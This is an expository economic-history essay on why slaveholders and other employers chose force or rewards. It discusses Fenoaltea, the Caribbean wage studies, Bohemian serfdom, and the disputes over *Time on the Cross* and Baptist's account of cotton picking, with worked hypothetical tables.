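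Business agents are a partial exception. A slave who ran an owner's affairs at a distance needed as much judgment as anyone, and owners did manage such slaves with rewards. But Fenoaltea finds that these agents were more likely to remain slaves than others managed with rewards. Roman law restricted owners' ability to act through a free representative, which probably gave them a reason to keep a good agent enslaved.

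Fenoaltea also applies the theory to free workers. In the cotton mills of the industrial revolution, some employers beat only the younger children. Chwe attributed the beating of children to their poor alternatives. Fenoaltea agrees that children were less free to refuse such jobs, and adds that their ill will could do less damage. He also infers from the very long hours that employers did not expect sustained care from the children.

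Robert Owen, a mill owner and social reformer, banned beating and still made high annual profits, largely because his workers cooperated. A missionary society tried something similar on its Codrington plantations in Barbados, which it wanted to run as model estates based on mutual affection. The attempt failed, and drivers were still whipping people in the fields in 1827. Fenoaltea would predict this contrast between mill and cane field. But Owen made money without beatings in an industry where other employers beat children, so the nature of the task did not determine the method.

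His most direct evidence that punishment spoils careful work comes from the Watertown Arsenal, an American weapons factory that introduced new management methods in the years before the First World War. A machine-shop foreman there complained that punishing men for mistakes made them "terror-stricken" and afraid that they could not read the drawings correctly, and that his own job became harder. The foreman was only one witness, he disliked the new system, and he was describing free workers.

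### When the rule-maker cannot tell who is able

Punishment can also fail even when fear does not harm the work. In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013) compare rewards ("carrots") with penalties ("sticks") and deliberately leave out psychology. They ask how a "lawmaker", which can mean a parliament, a parent or a slaveholder, should get people to follow a rule.

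Penalties are better than rewards when everyone can comply at about the same cost and the lawmaker knows that cost. Nobody then has to be punished, whereas a reward goes to everyone the lawmaker sees complying. The same threat can also work on many people at once. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci imagine a dictator with a single bullet who can make six billion people work, as long as those people cannot coordinate.

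Punishment works poorly when the lawmaker does not know what to expect from each person, which De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci call a specification problem. They give the example of law professors who humiliate students for wrong answers. If the questions cover only the facts of the assigned case, any student who prepared can answer, and the threat makes everyone prepare. If the questions also require knowledge of politics or philosophy, the professor will humiliate some students who did prepare. They predict that rewards will be more common in societies with more specialization, and for more complex activities within each society.

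They also argue for rewards when a rule demands much more from some people than from others, as when one visitor has to clean a beach for a thousand. A penalty would get the beach clean but leave the cleaner much worse off than everyone else. This argument depends on the lawmaker caring about that inequality, and a slaveholder interested only in profit would not. The specification problem, however, also applies to slaveholders, because an owner loses something too by punishing people who cannot comply.

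In a hypothetical example, a cotton farm has a hundred enslaved pickers whose daily limits are spread evenly over a range averaging 100 pounds each. The owner knows the range but not each picker's limit, and sets one quota for all. Pickers who can reach the quota stop there, since picking more gains them nothing. Those who can't reach it pick as much as they can, because the overseer beats them harder the further they fall short. Each beating loses the owner the equivalent of 30 pounds of cotton through injuries and the overseer's time. The owner could instead let pickers keep a fifth of whatever they pick, and in this example that is enough to make them all pick as much as they can.

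| Range of ability (pounds a day) | Most profitable quota | Pickers beaten each day | Owner's net per picker, quota | Owner's net per picker, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pick 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 90 to 110 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 70 to 130 | 100 | 50 | 77.5 | 80 |
| 50 to 150 | 120 | 70 | 74.5 | 80 |

When all pickers are equally able, the quota costs nothing to enforce and brings in the whole 100 pounds. When their abilities differ slightly, the owner does best to set the quota at the most the weakest picker can pick. This avoids all beatings but lets the stronger pickers work below their capacity.

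If pickers' abilities range from 70 to 130 pounds, a quota of 70 would bring in only 70 pounds per picker. The owner does better with a quota of 100, although half the workers cannot meet it. The stronger half deliver 100 pounds each, and the weaker half, who are beaten despite doing their best, deliver 85 on average. That makes 92.5 pounds per picker, less 15 for the cost of the beatings. At this range the reward is slightly more profitable. The two methods break even at a range of about 77 to 123, and the reward's advantage grows as abilities spread further.

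The owner's loss from not knowing each picker's ability comes entirely from the cost of the beatings and from the lower quota the owner sets to limit that cost. If beatings cost nothing, the most profitable quota would be the most the strongest picker could pick. The overseer would beat almost everyone every day, and the owner would get the full 100 pounds however widely ability varied.

An owner who learned each picker's limit could set individual quotas and avoid the problem. In many occupations owners cannot learn these limits, and *Slavery and Information* (Dari-Mattiacci 2013) uses this to explain which slaves gained freedom. In its model, owners need to reward slaves who know much more about their work than the owners do (asymmetric information). The likelihood of manumission therefore depends on how much the owner could observe.

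Dari-Mattiacci and Fenoaltea agree about most occupations, because careful work is usually also hard to observe. They should disagree about delicate work that is easy to inspect, such as weaving cloth in which any flaw shows. If fear spoils such work, owners should have used rewards, but if force fails only when owners cannot observe the work, the whip should have worked well enough. Evidence from the gold washers of the Chocó cannot show which explanation is right, because their work required care and also gave them chances to hide gold.

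### Skilled slaves, awkward crops and other hard cases

Enslaved people did a great deal of skilled and careful work, which is an obvious objection to Fenoaltea's theory. They made iron, built houses, taught children and managed estates. Fenoaltea can accept this because his theory is about how owners manage slaves in each kind of work, and he expects owners to use rewards in these jobs. But if careful work requires rewards and a prospect of freedom, slavery should gradually disappear from these jobs. He compares slavery to a country's exports: it lasts longest in the sector where it has the greatest advantage, but that sector need not be the largest while slaves are plentiful. This makes the theory harder to refute, because it allows for slaves in any occupation as long as there are enough of them.

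Crops also do not divide neatly into those that suit forced labor and those that don't. Adam Smith thought corn was not profitable enough to cover the expense of slaves. But Fenoaltea points out that large estates have often grown grain with closely supervised serfs or wage workers, so driving people in grain fields was clearly possible. The absence of slaves from wheat farms in the American North therefore needs another explanation, perhaps the long winter, when an owner must still feed slaves but a farmer can do without hired hands. For lumbering, Fenoaltea suggests that winter storms, dense settlement and the closeness of Canada made slavery less practical in the North. Tobacco needs attention plant by plant, which might seem to make it unsuited to force, yet enslaved workers grew it in Virginia for two centuries.

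Another risk is fitting the category to the outcome. Fenoaltea classed the Chocó mines as care-intensive because of their high manumission rates, and he inferred from the long hours of mill children that their work needed little care. His comparison of cotton with vines is more convincing because the value of the property at risk can be measured without knowing how owners treated their workers. A proper test would classify many occupations this way before looking at the punishments.

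Walter Scheidel argues in *The comparative economics of slavery in the Greco-Roman world* (2008) that the success of chattel slavery depended on the economic activity, the incentive system, the society's values and the commitments the society required of its free people. On this account, the type of work is only part of the explanation, since free people's commitments have nothing to do with the task.

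Some cases remain difficult under every version of the theory. Sailing a warship took skill and attention, yet navies were notorious for brutal discipline. Fenoaltea answers that everyone aboard depended on each man accepting severe risks, and that sailors could not escape. This may be right, but both considerations are separate from effort and care. The Roman vineyard, his best agricultural example, poses a similar problem. Columella disliked chain gangs, but he also wrote that chained slaves commonly tended the vines, because the work needed quick minds and troublemakers tended to have them.

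American artisans and house servants are probably the hardest case. Owners freed about 0.06 percent of the country's 4 million slaves each year, or about 2,400 people. Even if only one in ten slaves did craft or household work, and everyone freed came from that group, their yearly chance of freedom would still have been 0.6 percent. At that rate, a servant with thirty years of work ahead would have had about a one in six chance of ever being freed.

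## Econometric tests of when employers use force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts that employers will use more force when workers' output becomes more valuable and less when workers' alternatives improve. A labor shortage can do both, so it could increase or reduce the use of force. These predictions are hard to test with historical records because regions with harsh employers usually differ from milder ones in many other respects. The better studies look for a change that employers did not cause, such as a fall in the world price of sugar.

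### Prosecuting British workers who quit

Until 1875, Britain's Master and Servant Acts made it a crime for workers to quit before their contracts ended. Suppose a miner has signed on for a year and the price of coal then rises. Other mines raise their pay to attract more workers, so the miner wants to leave just when his employer most wants to keep him. The law lets the employer threaten to prosecute him instead of matching the offer, but some miners will leave anyway and end up in court.

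Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, used price changes in textiles, iron and coal to test whether prosecutions rose with demand for workers, and found that they did. The repeal of the law behind these prosecutions allowed a second test. As Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015) summarize the results in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, price rises between 1858 and 1875 did not lead to higher wages. After repeal, between 1876 and 1890, wages rose in the counties that had prosecuted the most, and they also followed demand more closely. Workers there probably gained overall, but wages that follow demand also fall further in a slump, so the old law may have made their pay steadier as well as lower.

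The finding about prosecutions is less secure than it first appeared. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced all the regression tables, but the results held up in only half of their further checks. One check compared prosecutions under this law with prosecutions for other offenses, because a coal boom could bring more young men and more police into a county and so raise prosecutions of every kind. Another check allowed for good and bad years specific to each region. The results were sensitive to both, so part of the apparent effect may come from other changes in boom years.

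Evidence from Puerto Rico is similar. Unskilled workers there had to work for landowners between 1849 and 1874. According to Dippel and colleagues, Bobonis and Morrow found that landowners used more coercion when the price of coffee rose.

### Sugar and planter power after slavery in the Caribbean

Slavery in the British West Indies ended on August 1, 1838, and in many colonies half or more of the former slaves had left the plantations by early autumn. Wages jumped, but by 1848 they had fallen back to their level before emancipation because the planters had learned to use the law against their former slaves.

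Planters dominated the colonial legislatures, courts and police. If a worker left mid-season, the planter could evict them from their estate cottage and destroy the crops on its plot. Governments kept public land off the market or sold it only at high prices, and often taxed small plots more heavily than large estates. Magistrates, many of them former overseers, jailed people for trespassing on abandoned plantations, which they treated as theft. Some colonies also paid to bring in indentured workers from India. Most of these measures left people formally free to refuse plantation work, but they were "guns" in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sense.

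Between 1838 and 1913 the price of sugar fell by three quarters, which should have reduced the demand for labor and therefore wages, yet wages and sugar prices were uncorrelated. Dippel and colleagues argue that a second effect of the lower price canceled the first. As plantations failed, planters lost their political power and their ability to keep people off the land, which raised wages because workers could earn more elsewhere.

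To separate the two effects, they collected annual reports from 14 colonies, with 944 observations of wages and 856 of the number of people jailed. They measured the planters' strength by sugar's share of exports. In 1838 every colony specialized in sugar, but by 1913 five had abandoned it and five still exported little else. The table shows the changes their estimates imply for the whole period, converted to percentages.

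| Colony's path | Wages: cheaper sugar | Wages: weaker planters | Wages: both | Incarceration rate: weaker planters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in sugar | −21% | 0% | −21% | 0% |
| Partly left sugar | −21% | +27% | 0% | −29% |
| Left sugar completely | −21% | +55% | +22% | −54% |

The difference is clearest between the Virgin Islands and Barbados. Hurricanes wrecked the sugar works in the Virgin Islands, and planters there were too indebted to rebuild while the price of sugar was low. Many abandoned their land, and former slaves raised livestock on small plots of their own. In Barbados, planters went on growing sugar on all the available land. Within 20 years, relative to Barbados, wages in the Virgin Islands had risen by a factor of about 2.7 and the incarceration rate had fallen by 1.5 percentage points, a very large change when the usual rate was about 2 percent.

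Among colonies with equally strong planters, Dippel and colleagues found no link between the price of sugar and the number of people jailed. Low prices seem to have reduced coercion only by ruining plantations. This fits their own model better than Acemoglu and Wolitzky's, in which each employer buys guns alone and buys fewer as soon as output loses value. In Dippel and colleagues' model, planters lobby the government for coercive laws, and get none once they are too few to have much influence.

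Cause and effect could also run the other way. If workers found better opportunities first, plantations would have lost their labor and sugar would have declined. Dippel and colleagues therefore looked at two things that neither planters nor workers could change, how much of each colony's land suited sugar and where hurricanes struck. An expert built the land index from factors such as rainfall, slope and soil, weighting them with data from Sri Lanka so that Caribbean farming could not influence the result. Estimates based on suitability and hurricanes were almost the same as the original ones.

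This does not entirely solve the problem, because land also affects wages in ways that have nothing to do with coercion. Grenada gave up sugar because its land was well suited to cocoa, and a family that can grow cocoa can hold out for a higher wage even if no law changes. Abandoned plantations also give people somewhere to farm, and the remaining planters may fail to keep them off because there is too much land to guard. In Jamaica the number of small freeholds rose from 2,114 in 1838 to almost 112,000 in 1890. The wages are therefore good evidence that better alternatives help workers, but weaker evidence that they do so by reducing coercion.

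The incarceration figures are meant to fill this gap, but they are crude. They include people jailed for any offense and mainly reflect the laws against squatting. In Grenada, however, two thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 involved the kinds of coercion that Dippel and colleagues describe. A low incarceration figure could also mean that people were too afraid of jail to squat, but that fear would have kept wages down, and wages rose where incarceration fell.

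Other checks also support their account. None of the crops that replaced sugar had the same significant link to low wages, so the pattern is not a general result of depending on one export. Fourteen colonies are a small sample, but the results held in tests designed for small samples. The authors explained in a VoxEU column that they preferred similar islands to a larger, more varied group. In the published version, Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2020) add that formal agricultural employment fell where planters lost power and wages rose. If employers had just wanted more workers, employment should have risen along with wages.

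### Scarce serfs in Bohemia

The Caribbean planters who lost power were short of workers and coerced less, although under Domar's theory scarce labor should lead to more coercion. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie (2017) tested the theory within a single serf society, Bohemia, so that political differences between countries could not explain the result.

Klein and Ogilvie's data cover 11,349 serf villages in 1757. They found that on balance more land per worker led to more coercion, as Domar would expect. The effect was much larger when they included animal labor as well as human labor, and it weakened as land became more plentiful. One possible reason for the weakening is that serfs' alternatives improved as labor became scarcer, which would partly offset the lords' greater demand for their work. Another is that lords were reaching a physical limit, since a family that already worked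 most of the week for its lord had few days left to give.

The main threat to this result is that coercion could have changed the amount of land per worker. Serfs may have fled the harshest lords, or had fewer surviving children under them, leaving those villages with plenty of land per worker and heavy obligations. Labor scarcity would then look like the cause of coercion when it was partly a consequence. Comparing villages in a single year is a poor way to separate the two effects.

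Even if the result is right, it concerns lords who already had the legal power to hold their serfs. Studying one society keeps its laws roughly constant, but those laws also determine whether a labor shortage helps workers. A Bohemian serf who could not legally move gained little from empty land on another estate. A former slave in the Virgin Islands could put cattle on an abandoned plantation because the few remaining planters were too weak to prevent it. Extra land therefore seems to have encouraged coercion where lords controlled the land and discouraged coercion where workers could use it.

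Coercion also depends on the price of the crop. Sugar was losing value while Caribbean workers' alternatives improved, and both changes pushed toward less coercion. So neither study can show how a labor shortage would affect coercion if it raised both the price of output and the value of workers' alternatives, as the Black Death may have done in Western Europe. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in a later version of the Bohemian study, note that historical evidence had seemed to refute Domar. The Bohemian evidence shows that he could be right about some serf societies, but not that labor scarcity explains serfdom in general.

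### Mill children and child soldiers

Chwe's account of beaten mill children and Beber and Blattman's account of child soldiers both rest on the children's poor alternatives. But children are also easier to frighten than adults and less able to hit back, and, as Fenoaltea noted, their resentment can do less damage. Any of these differences would lead an employer or a commander to use more force on children, even if children's alternatives were no worse than adults'. The Caribbean evidence is stronger on this point because the alternatives changed for workers who were adults throughout.

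Comparing the wages of beaten and unbeaten children might seem a better test. In Chwe's model, however, the harsher employer may pay either more or less. Take children who succeed at their work half the time, and three mills:

| Mill | Value of the job the child would accept | Gap between success and failure needed | Pay for success | Punishment for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
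| Demands harder work | 0 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Hires poorer children | −3 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The second and third mills both punish more severely than the first, but one pays more and the other pays less. If beaten children earned higher wages, this could mean that their employers demanded more effort, or that parents would not send a child to a brutal mill unless it paid more. Neither possibility would contradict Chwe. A test of his explanation would have to compare children who did the same work but would have fared differently if they had refused it.

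The same applies to rebel armies. If commanders rewarded adults and threatened children, the reason might be that adults had better alternatives, but it might also be that adults were more valuable as fighters or could desert more easily. A change that improved life outside the army for some children but not others would be more informative than any comparison of children with adults.

### Cheaper labor or more output

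The prediction that coercion falls when workers have better alternatives has the best support, mainly from the Caribbean. Evidence from Britain and Puerto Rico supports the prediction that coercion rises with demand for workers, though the British result is fragile. These studies measure when employers chose force but seldom how much it raised output, and an employer can profit from force even if output doesn't rise.

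In Dippel and colleagues' model, for example, a plantation worker produces the same amount of sugar however harsh the laws are. Suppose this sugar is worth 100, a worker who leaves could grow food worth 40 on a small farm, and planter and worker split the gain from working together equally. The worker then gets 70. If the planters pass laws that keep people off the better land, so that a small farm yields only 20, the worker will accept 60. The planter gains 10, less the cost of enforcing the laws. Sugar output stays the same, and a family pushed onto the worse land grows half as much food.

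## Plantation records and the productivity of American slavery

Planters in the American South kept account books, and the 1860 census recorded each farm's crops, land and slaves. Economists can use these records to measure output directly, which they could not do in the studies of British courts, sugar colonies and serf villages.

The first cliometricians to study the South asked mainly about profit. Conrad and Meyer's 1958 article estimated that buying a male field hand returned 4.5 to 6.5 percent a year on typical cotton land and over 10 percent on the best soils in Mississippi. Other investments returned 6 to 8 percent or less. *The Economics of African American Slavery* (Sutch 2018) gives 6 to 8 percent as the best current guess for the whole South. But an ordinary return is weak evidence about productivity, because slave prices adjust to what buyers expect to earn.

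### How Fogel and Engerman measured productivity

In *Time on the Cross*, Fogel and Engerman (1974) asked how much a farm produced from its labor, land and capital. They compared Southern farms with each other using a sample of 5,229 farms that William Parker and Robert Gallman had drawn from the 1860 census. The sample linked each farm's crops to the census entries for the owner's household and slaves.

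They calculated what they called a geometric index of total factor productivity. In the notation that San José State University uses, it comes to

G = Q / (L^a × K^b × T^c)

Here Q is output, L labor, K capital and T land. The exponents a, b and c reflect the share of output that goes to pay for each input. If they add up to one, a plantation that uses twice as much of every input as a small farm and produces 2.56 times as much output scores 28 percent higher.

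Fogel and Engerman valued each product at a single national price so that they could add products such as cotton and corn into one total for output. By this measure, Southern agriculture was 35 percent more efficient than Northern agriculture, and Southern slave farms were 28 percent more efficient than Southern free farms.

Fogel and Engerman attributed the productivity of slave plantations to good management, hard-working slaves and above all the gang system, in which supervised teams worked at a set pace. In their description, one gang hoed the weeds around the cotton plants while a second followed with plows, and each forced the other to keep up. Fogel later reported that productivity rose noticeably on farms with more than 15 slaves, and took this as a sign that gangs were responsible. *Time on the Cross* also claimed that owners got this effort mainly through rewards and decent treatment.

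### Good harvests, women's work and the price of land

Critics attacked almost every step of the argument in *Time on the Cross*. In *Reckoning with Slavery* (1976), Paul David, Herbert Gutman, Peter Temin, Gavin Wright and Richard Sutch tried to reproduce the book's main results and reported errors throughout, all of which seemed to favor its thesis. Sutch's survey is therefore a participant's account, though Fogel eventually conceded some of its points.

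David and Temin objected that Fogel and Engerman's productivity index measures revenue per unit of input, which depends on much more than how hard or how well people work. A farm can score higher because its soil suits a valuable crop. Fogel and Engerman later dropped the claim that their figures showed enslaved workers were diligent, but they still defended the figures.

The year of the census also matters, because the census recorded the crops of 1859, when cotton yields were unusually high and the price held steady. Suppose a slave farm normally earns 70 percent of its revenue from cotton and a free farm earns 30 percent. If the cotton harvest is a quarter larger than usual and nothing else changes, revenue rises by 17.5 percent on the slave farm and 7.5 percent on the free farm. The good harvest alone makes the slave farm look about 9 percent more productive relative to the free farm.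 *The Effect of the 1859 Crop Year Upon Relative Productivity* finds that adjusting for the harvest removes much of the measured advantage of slave farms. It also finds that the harvest was relatively poor in the older cotton states, and leaves open whether the adjusted or the unadjusted figures better represent Southern farming.

Critics also argued that Fogel and Engerman had counted too little labor on slave farms. Counting workers instead of hours overstates the productivity of slave labor if slaves worked longer. Fogel and Engerman converted everyone into the equivalent of a prime male field hand, and Wright calculated that this cut the measured labor of enslaved women by about 30 percent. If women did half the field work and worked as effectively as men, total labor would be 15 percent too low. With a labor exponent of 0.6, the productivity index would then be about 10 percent too high.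 Wright found that without these weights, only middle-sized plantations in the Southwest had any advantage.

In a preliminary paper, *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking*, Olmstead and Rhode (2020) collected 755,005 daily records of the cotton that 7,022 enslaved people picked on 140 plantations. Women picked about 2 percent more per day than men before 1840 and 7 to 11 percent less afterward. Earlier researchers had put a woman's productivity at 43 to 80 percent of a man's. Picking used more labor than any other job on a cotton plantation, but women may have been further behind men in other work, such as plowing.

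Fogel and Engerman first measured land in acres, ignoring differences in fertility, and then by its cash value. Northern land was expensive partly because it was near railroads, so using cash value overstated how much land Northern farms used and made them look less productive. When Fogel and Engerman tried to correct for location, David and Temin complained that the correction had removed land from the calculation altogether. Fogel and Engerman replied that their critics had asked for the correction, but Sutch denies that they had.

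Wright's most damaging result was that, among farms with the same mix of crops, slave farms had no advantage over free farms, and large plantations had none over small ones. This is strong evidence against the idea that slaves produced more of a given crop from given inputs. But slavery could still have affected revenue, because owners chose the crops. Wright himself argued that planters succeeded largely because they could put women to work in cotton. Comparing only farms with the same crops leaves out whatever owners gained by forcing more people to grow the most valuable crop.

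Later researchers tried several other statistical methods and reached widely different conclusions. Sutch doubts that census data can settle whether large slave farms were technically more efficient than small ones.

### Did gangs make the difference?

The census did not record how planters organized work, so the link between gangs and productivity was an inference from farm size. According to Sutch, Fogel and Engerman had no evidence that planters in the 1850s used gangs widely, and their description of hoe and plow teams relied heavily on imagination. Wright argues that gangs were going out of use by 1840.

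Some planters set the pace for whole groups. Charles Ball, a Maryland man whom a slave trader sold to a South Carolina cotton planter in 1805, described how the overseer made the fastest worker, Simon, lead the row. Everyone else had to keep up with him, and the overseer could see at a glance who had fallen behind. Ball's account shows that the method existed, but it describes one plantation in 1805, so it cannot establish how common the method was or how much it added to output.

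In Olmstead and Rhode's data, enslaved people picked more cotton per day on larger plantations, even though they picked individually and not in coordinated gangs. Something other than gangs must explain that advantage, and it may also explain some of the advantage larger plantations had in other work. Larger plantations could have had better land, newer seed or stricter overseers.

### Four times as much cotton in a day

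The dispute over *Time on the Cross* was largely about a single year. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, used the records of 142 plantations, covering 509 crop years, to follow picking over six decades. The average amount that an enslaved person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, or 2.3 percent a year. This is consistent with national figures, which show cotton output growing 2.4 percentage points a year faster than the enslaved farm workforce in cotton-growing counties.

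Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the increase in daily picking to new seeds. Machines played no part, because every attempt to build a mechanical picker in this period failed. Georgia Green Seed, the cotton that Southerners grew in the eighteenth century, gave low yields and was hard to pick. Planters later bred varieties from Mexican cotton with much larger bolls, the pods that hold the fiber, so a picker could gather more with each movement of the hand. An earlier historian, Franklee Whartenby, estimated that daily averages rose from 50 or 60 pounds to between 125 and 150 after a variety called Petit Gulf arrived in the late 1820s.

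In *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), the historian Edward Baptist instead attributed the same increase mainly to torture. His *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* (2016) describes planters on the new cotton lands who abolished customary breaks, laid out long rows in which stragglers stood out, and used a heavier whip than people from older regions had seen. At harvest, they set a minimum weight for each picker, whipped those who fell short, and raised the quota for those who exceeded it.

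Baptist relies heavily on former slaves' accounts of their work, and there is no good reason to doubt that planters used scales and whips together. But some of his figures exaggerate the rise in the amount of cotton picked. He compares an average of 28 pounds a day in South Carolina in 1801 with 341 pounds on a good day in Mississippi in 1846. This suggests a twelvefold rise, but the full records show a fourfold one.

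His quota system is also vulnerable to what economists call the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because high output today raises the quota tomorrow. If a woman with a quota of 100 pounds picks 150 once, she may have to do it every day, so she does better to stop near 100 and hide her ability. A rising quota alone would not draw out this hidden speed, but a planter could compare her with other pickers or whip people he merely suspected of holding back.

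### Sea Island cotton as a comparison

To separate the effects of seeds and whipping, Olmstead and Rhode compared ordinary upland cotton with Sea Island cotton, a separate species with long, fine fibers that planters grew near the coast of South Carolina and Georgia. Olmstead (2015), in *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told*, reports that daily picking rates on Sea Island plantations barely rose. Output per slave in rice and tobacco also rose little. The planters who grew these crops could also whip slaves, and would surely have heard about a method that quadrupled output. Olmstead also asks why slaveholders in 1800, who were already brutal, would have settled for a quarter of what they could extract.

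In *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”*, Baptist answers that coastal planters managed their workers differently. They used the task system, a fixed daily assignment after which people could go home, and long-established slave communities had kept those assignments from growing. Picking there could have stagnated because of the seed or because of the task system, and the comparison does not show which. The objection is fair, and it also applies to rice. Baptist accepts, however, that better seeds probably contributed to the gain on upland plantations.

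One reader who commented on Baptist's post noted that picking rates for upland cotton also grew in the older states near the Atlantic, by 1.52 percent a year against 2.13 percent in the newer cotton states. Even the slower rate multiplies output by about two and a half over 60 years. The reader concluded that the method of management made little difference, but Baptist places the task system only in the coastal lowlands and says planters already pushed people hard in inland South Carolina, where Ball worked.

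Another reader made the stronger point that planters already had picking books and whips in 1805. Coercion could explain sixty years of growth only if planters kept inventing better ways to coerce, pickers kept finding faster ways to pick, and both passed these methods on. He found no evidence in Baptist's book that they did. The seed varieties, by contrast, have names and dates, and sellers advertised them in newspapers.

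Baptist also points to India, where British officials brought in American seeds, gins and even planters, but not slavery, and could not compete. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Olmstead and Rhode describe how Southern breeders worked for decades to adapt Mexican cotton to local soils and frosts. American seed might easily have done badly in India whoever picked the cotton. Baptist also cites the apparent end of growth in picking rates after 1865, but war and emancipation changed much besides the use of the whip.

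Olmstead also objects that planters would have had to lower quotas regularly as well as raise them, while Baptist describes only increases. One person's picking could vary by 30 percent or more from one day to the next, and everyone's fell late in the season as the bolls ran out. Olmstead and Rhode (2020) say the daily records raise severe problems for the "pushing" theory, and in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018) they accuse Baptist and two other historians of mishandling evidence. But planters also used old records to judge what a picker should manage, so a quota could have allowed for the season and still risen from year to year.

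Seeds are the better explanation for the growth in cotton picking, but the whip may still have greatly raised the amount picked at any given time. Suppose that people picked 30 pounds a day under threat in 1801 and would have picked 20 without it, and that by 1862 the figures were 120 and 80. Force would account for a third of the cotton in both years but none of the fourfold increase. Better seeds might also have made planters more violent, since in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model employers use more force when a worker's output becomes more valuable. If so, former slaves could have been right that the violence grew, even though it was a result of higher productivity and not the main cause.

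### Counting whippings

The dispute over *Time on the Cross* was also about how often planters whipped people. One planter's diary became a focus because the same count of whippings gives a low average per person and a high rate of public punishment. On a hypothetical plantation with 150 field hands and 75 whippings a year, the average hand is whipped once every two years, which a defender could call mild. But someone is whipped about every five days, and if the overseer does it in front of the other hands, each of them sees about 75 whippings a year.

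The second figure is more useful for judging how a threat affects the whole workforce, since people learn what will happen to them by watching others. Baptist tells of a man in Mississippi who fought back when a driver tried to whip him to make him keep pace. The overseer shot him dead, and the others went on hoeing. A tally of whippings would not include this killing. Fogel and Engerman quoted the journalist Frederick Law Olmsted's description of a Mississippi hoe gang as evidence of teamwork, but Sutch points out that they omitted Olmsted's remark that the whip was "evidently in constant use".

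Neither figure measures how much cotton a whipping produced, and a complete picking book would not help much. A man who usually picks 100 pounds might bring in 75 one Monday because of rain or illness. If the overseer whips him that night and he picks 100 again on Tuesday, the account book will show an increase of a third after a whipping. But he would probably have picked about 100 on Tuesday anyway, because Monday was unusually bad. An overseer who always whipped people after their worst days would see them improve most of the time and could sincerely believe that whipping worked.

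A whipped worker's own record can also understate the effect of the whipping on the plantation's output. If pain reduced a man's picking from his usual 100 pounds to 90, while forty people who had watched each picked two pounds more, his record would show a loss of 10 pounds but the plantation would gain 70. To measure the effect properly, a researcher would need similar plantations where the use of the whip differed for reasons unrelated to the crop or the workers. Account books record weights, dates and prices with some precision, but not what people would have picked without the threat of whipping.

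### Workers who could not quit

Planters could also have profited from slavery without getting more cotton from each worker. Suresh Naidu, who co-wrote the study of British prosecutions and the model of the American economy in 1860, argues that slavery spared planters the turnover and wage premiums of free labor.

Picking limited how much cotton a plantation could produce, so an employer whose workers left in October could lose part of the year's crop. Free workers could use this to demand higher pay during the harvest. Enslaved workers could not bargain by threatening to leave, although some did run away.

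Hiring more free workers can also raise the wages of those already employed. If a farmer employs ten people at 60 each and has to offer 66 to attract an eleventh, he will probably have to pay everyone 66. The eleventh worker then costs him 126: 66 in wages and 60 in raises for the other ten. A planter who buys an eleventh slave pays the market price but does not have to give the first ten anything more.

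Hanes (1996), in *Turnover cost and the distribution of slave labor in Anglo-America*, argues that slaves in the eighteenth-century British Empire and the American South were concentrated in farming, ironworks and domestic service because replacing a worker who left was especially costly in those lines of work. Where there was no slavery, employers in the same lines of work relied on indentured servants, employment agencies or deferred pay. Turnover helps explain why slaves did household service and ironworking, which Fenoaltea's theory says are badly suited to force. An owner might have wanted a cook who could not leave, even if he had to treat her well to get good meals.

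The theory also fits the small share of slaves who lived in towns, where an employer could presumably replace a worker more quickly. In 1850 about 4 percent of slaves lived in Southern towns and cities, compared with 10 percent of white people. Slave prices also influenced these numbers. According to the economist Claudia Goldin, urban slavery declined in the 1850s almost entirely because prices rose so fast that town owners sold their slaves.

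Free workers may also want extra pay to live somewhere unhealthy, while an owner can send enslaved workers there. Allen and colleagues find that disease, farm productivity and the ease of escape were strongly related to where people lived and what they earned in 1860, but in different ways for free and enslaved workers. In their model, owners assign enslaved workers to whatever work yields the most profit, regardless of how it affects them.

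Owning slaves meant feeding them all year, including the months when cotton needed little work. Most planters kept them busy with corn and hogs, and farms with at least 50 acres of improved land typically grew more grain than they consumed. In August, when neither cotton nor corn needed much attention, planters had slaves strip the green leaves from the corn for cattle feed, which cut the grain harvest by 10 to 18 percent.

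## Rewards inside slavery, from free afternoons to purchased freedom

Owners who could whip their workers often also rewarded them with free afternoons, cash for extra output, a share of outside earnings and sometimes the chance to buy their freedom. The law let owners rely on force alone, so those who offered rewards presumably thought they got something force could not get them, or got it more cheaply.

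### Free time after a fixed day's work

The task system of coastal South Carolina and Georgia let enslaved people stop work once they finished their daily assignment. *Work and Culture* (Morgan 1982) gives the basic field task as a quarter of an acre. Rice needed little supervision, and drainage ditches divided the fields into convenient units, so a driver (an enslaved foreman) could check a finished task without watching anyone do it. Tasks outside the fields included ginning 20 to 30 pounds of cotton or making three barrels, according to the National Park Service.

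Former slaves recalled that a good worker could finish the day's work between noon and two o'clock, as Morgan (1983) reports in *The Ownership of Property by Slaves in the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Low Country*. One man who started before dawn on light ground was sometimes done by nine. Planters also tried to reward care by giving each person the same plot all season, so that anyone who weeded badly in May would have more weeds to pull in June.

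Custom mostly prevented a ratchet effect, in which planters would raise the task when people finished early. Low-country planters required 100 fence poles a day in the 1750s and 100 to 125 rails a century later, although a former driver remembered men who split 200 in a day to have the next day free. A planter who raised a customary task risked his neighbors' disapproval and a mass escape to the swamps. But custom did not protect everyone. Harry Porter, a former field hand, said his master gave people more work the next day if they finished even half an hour before sundown.

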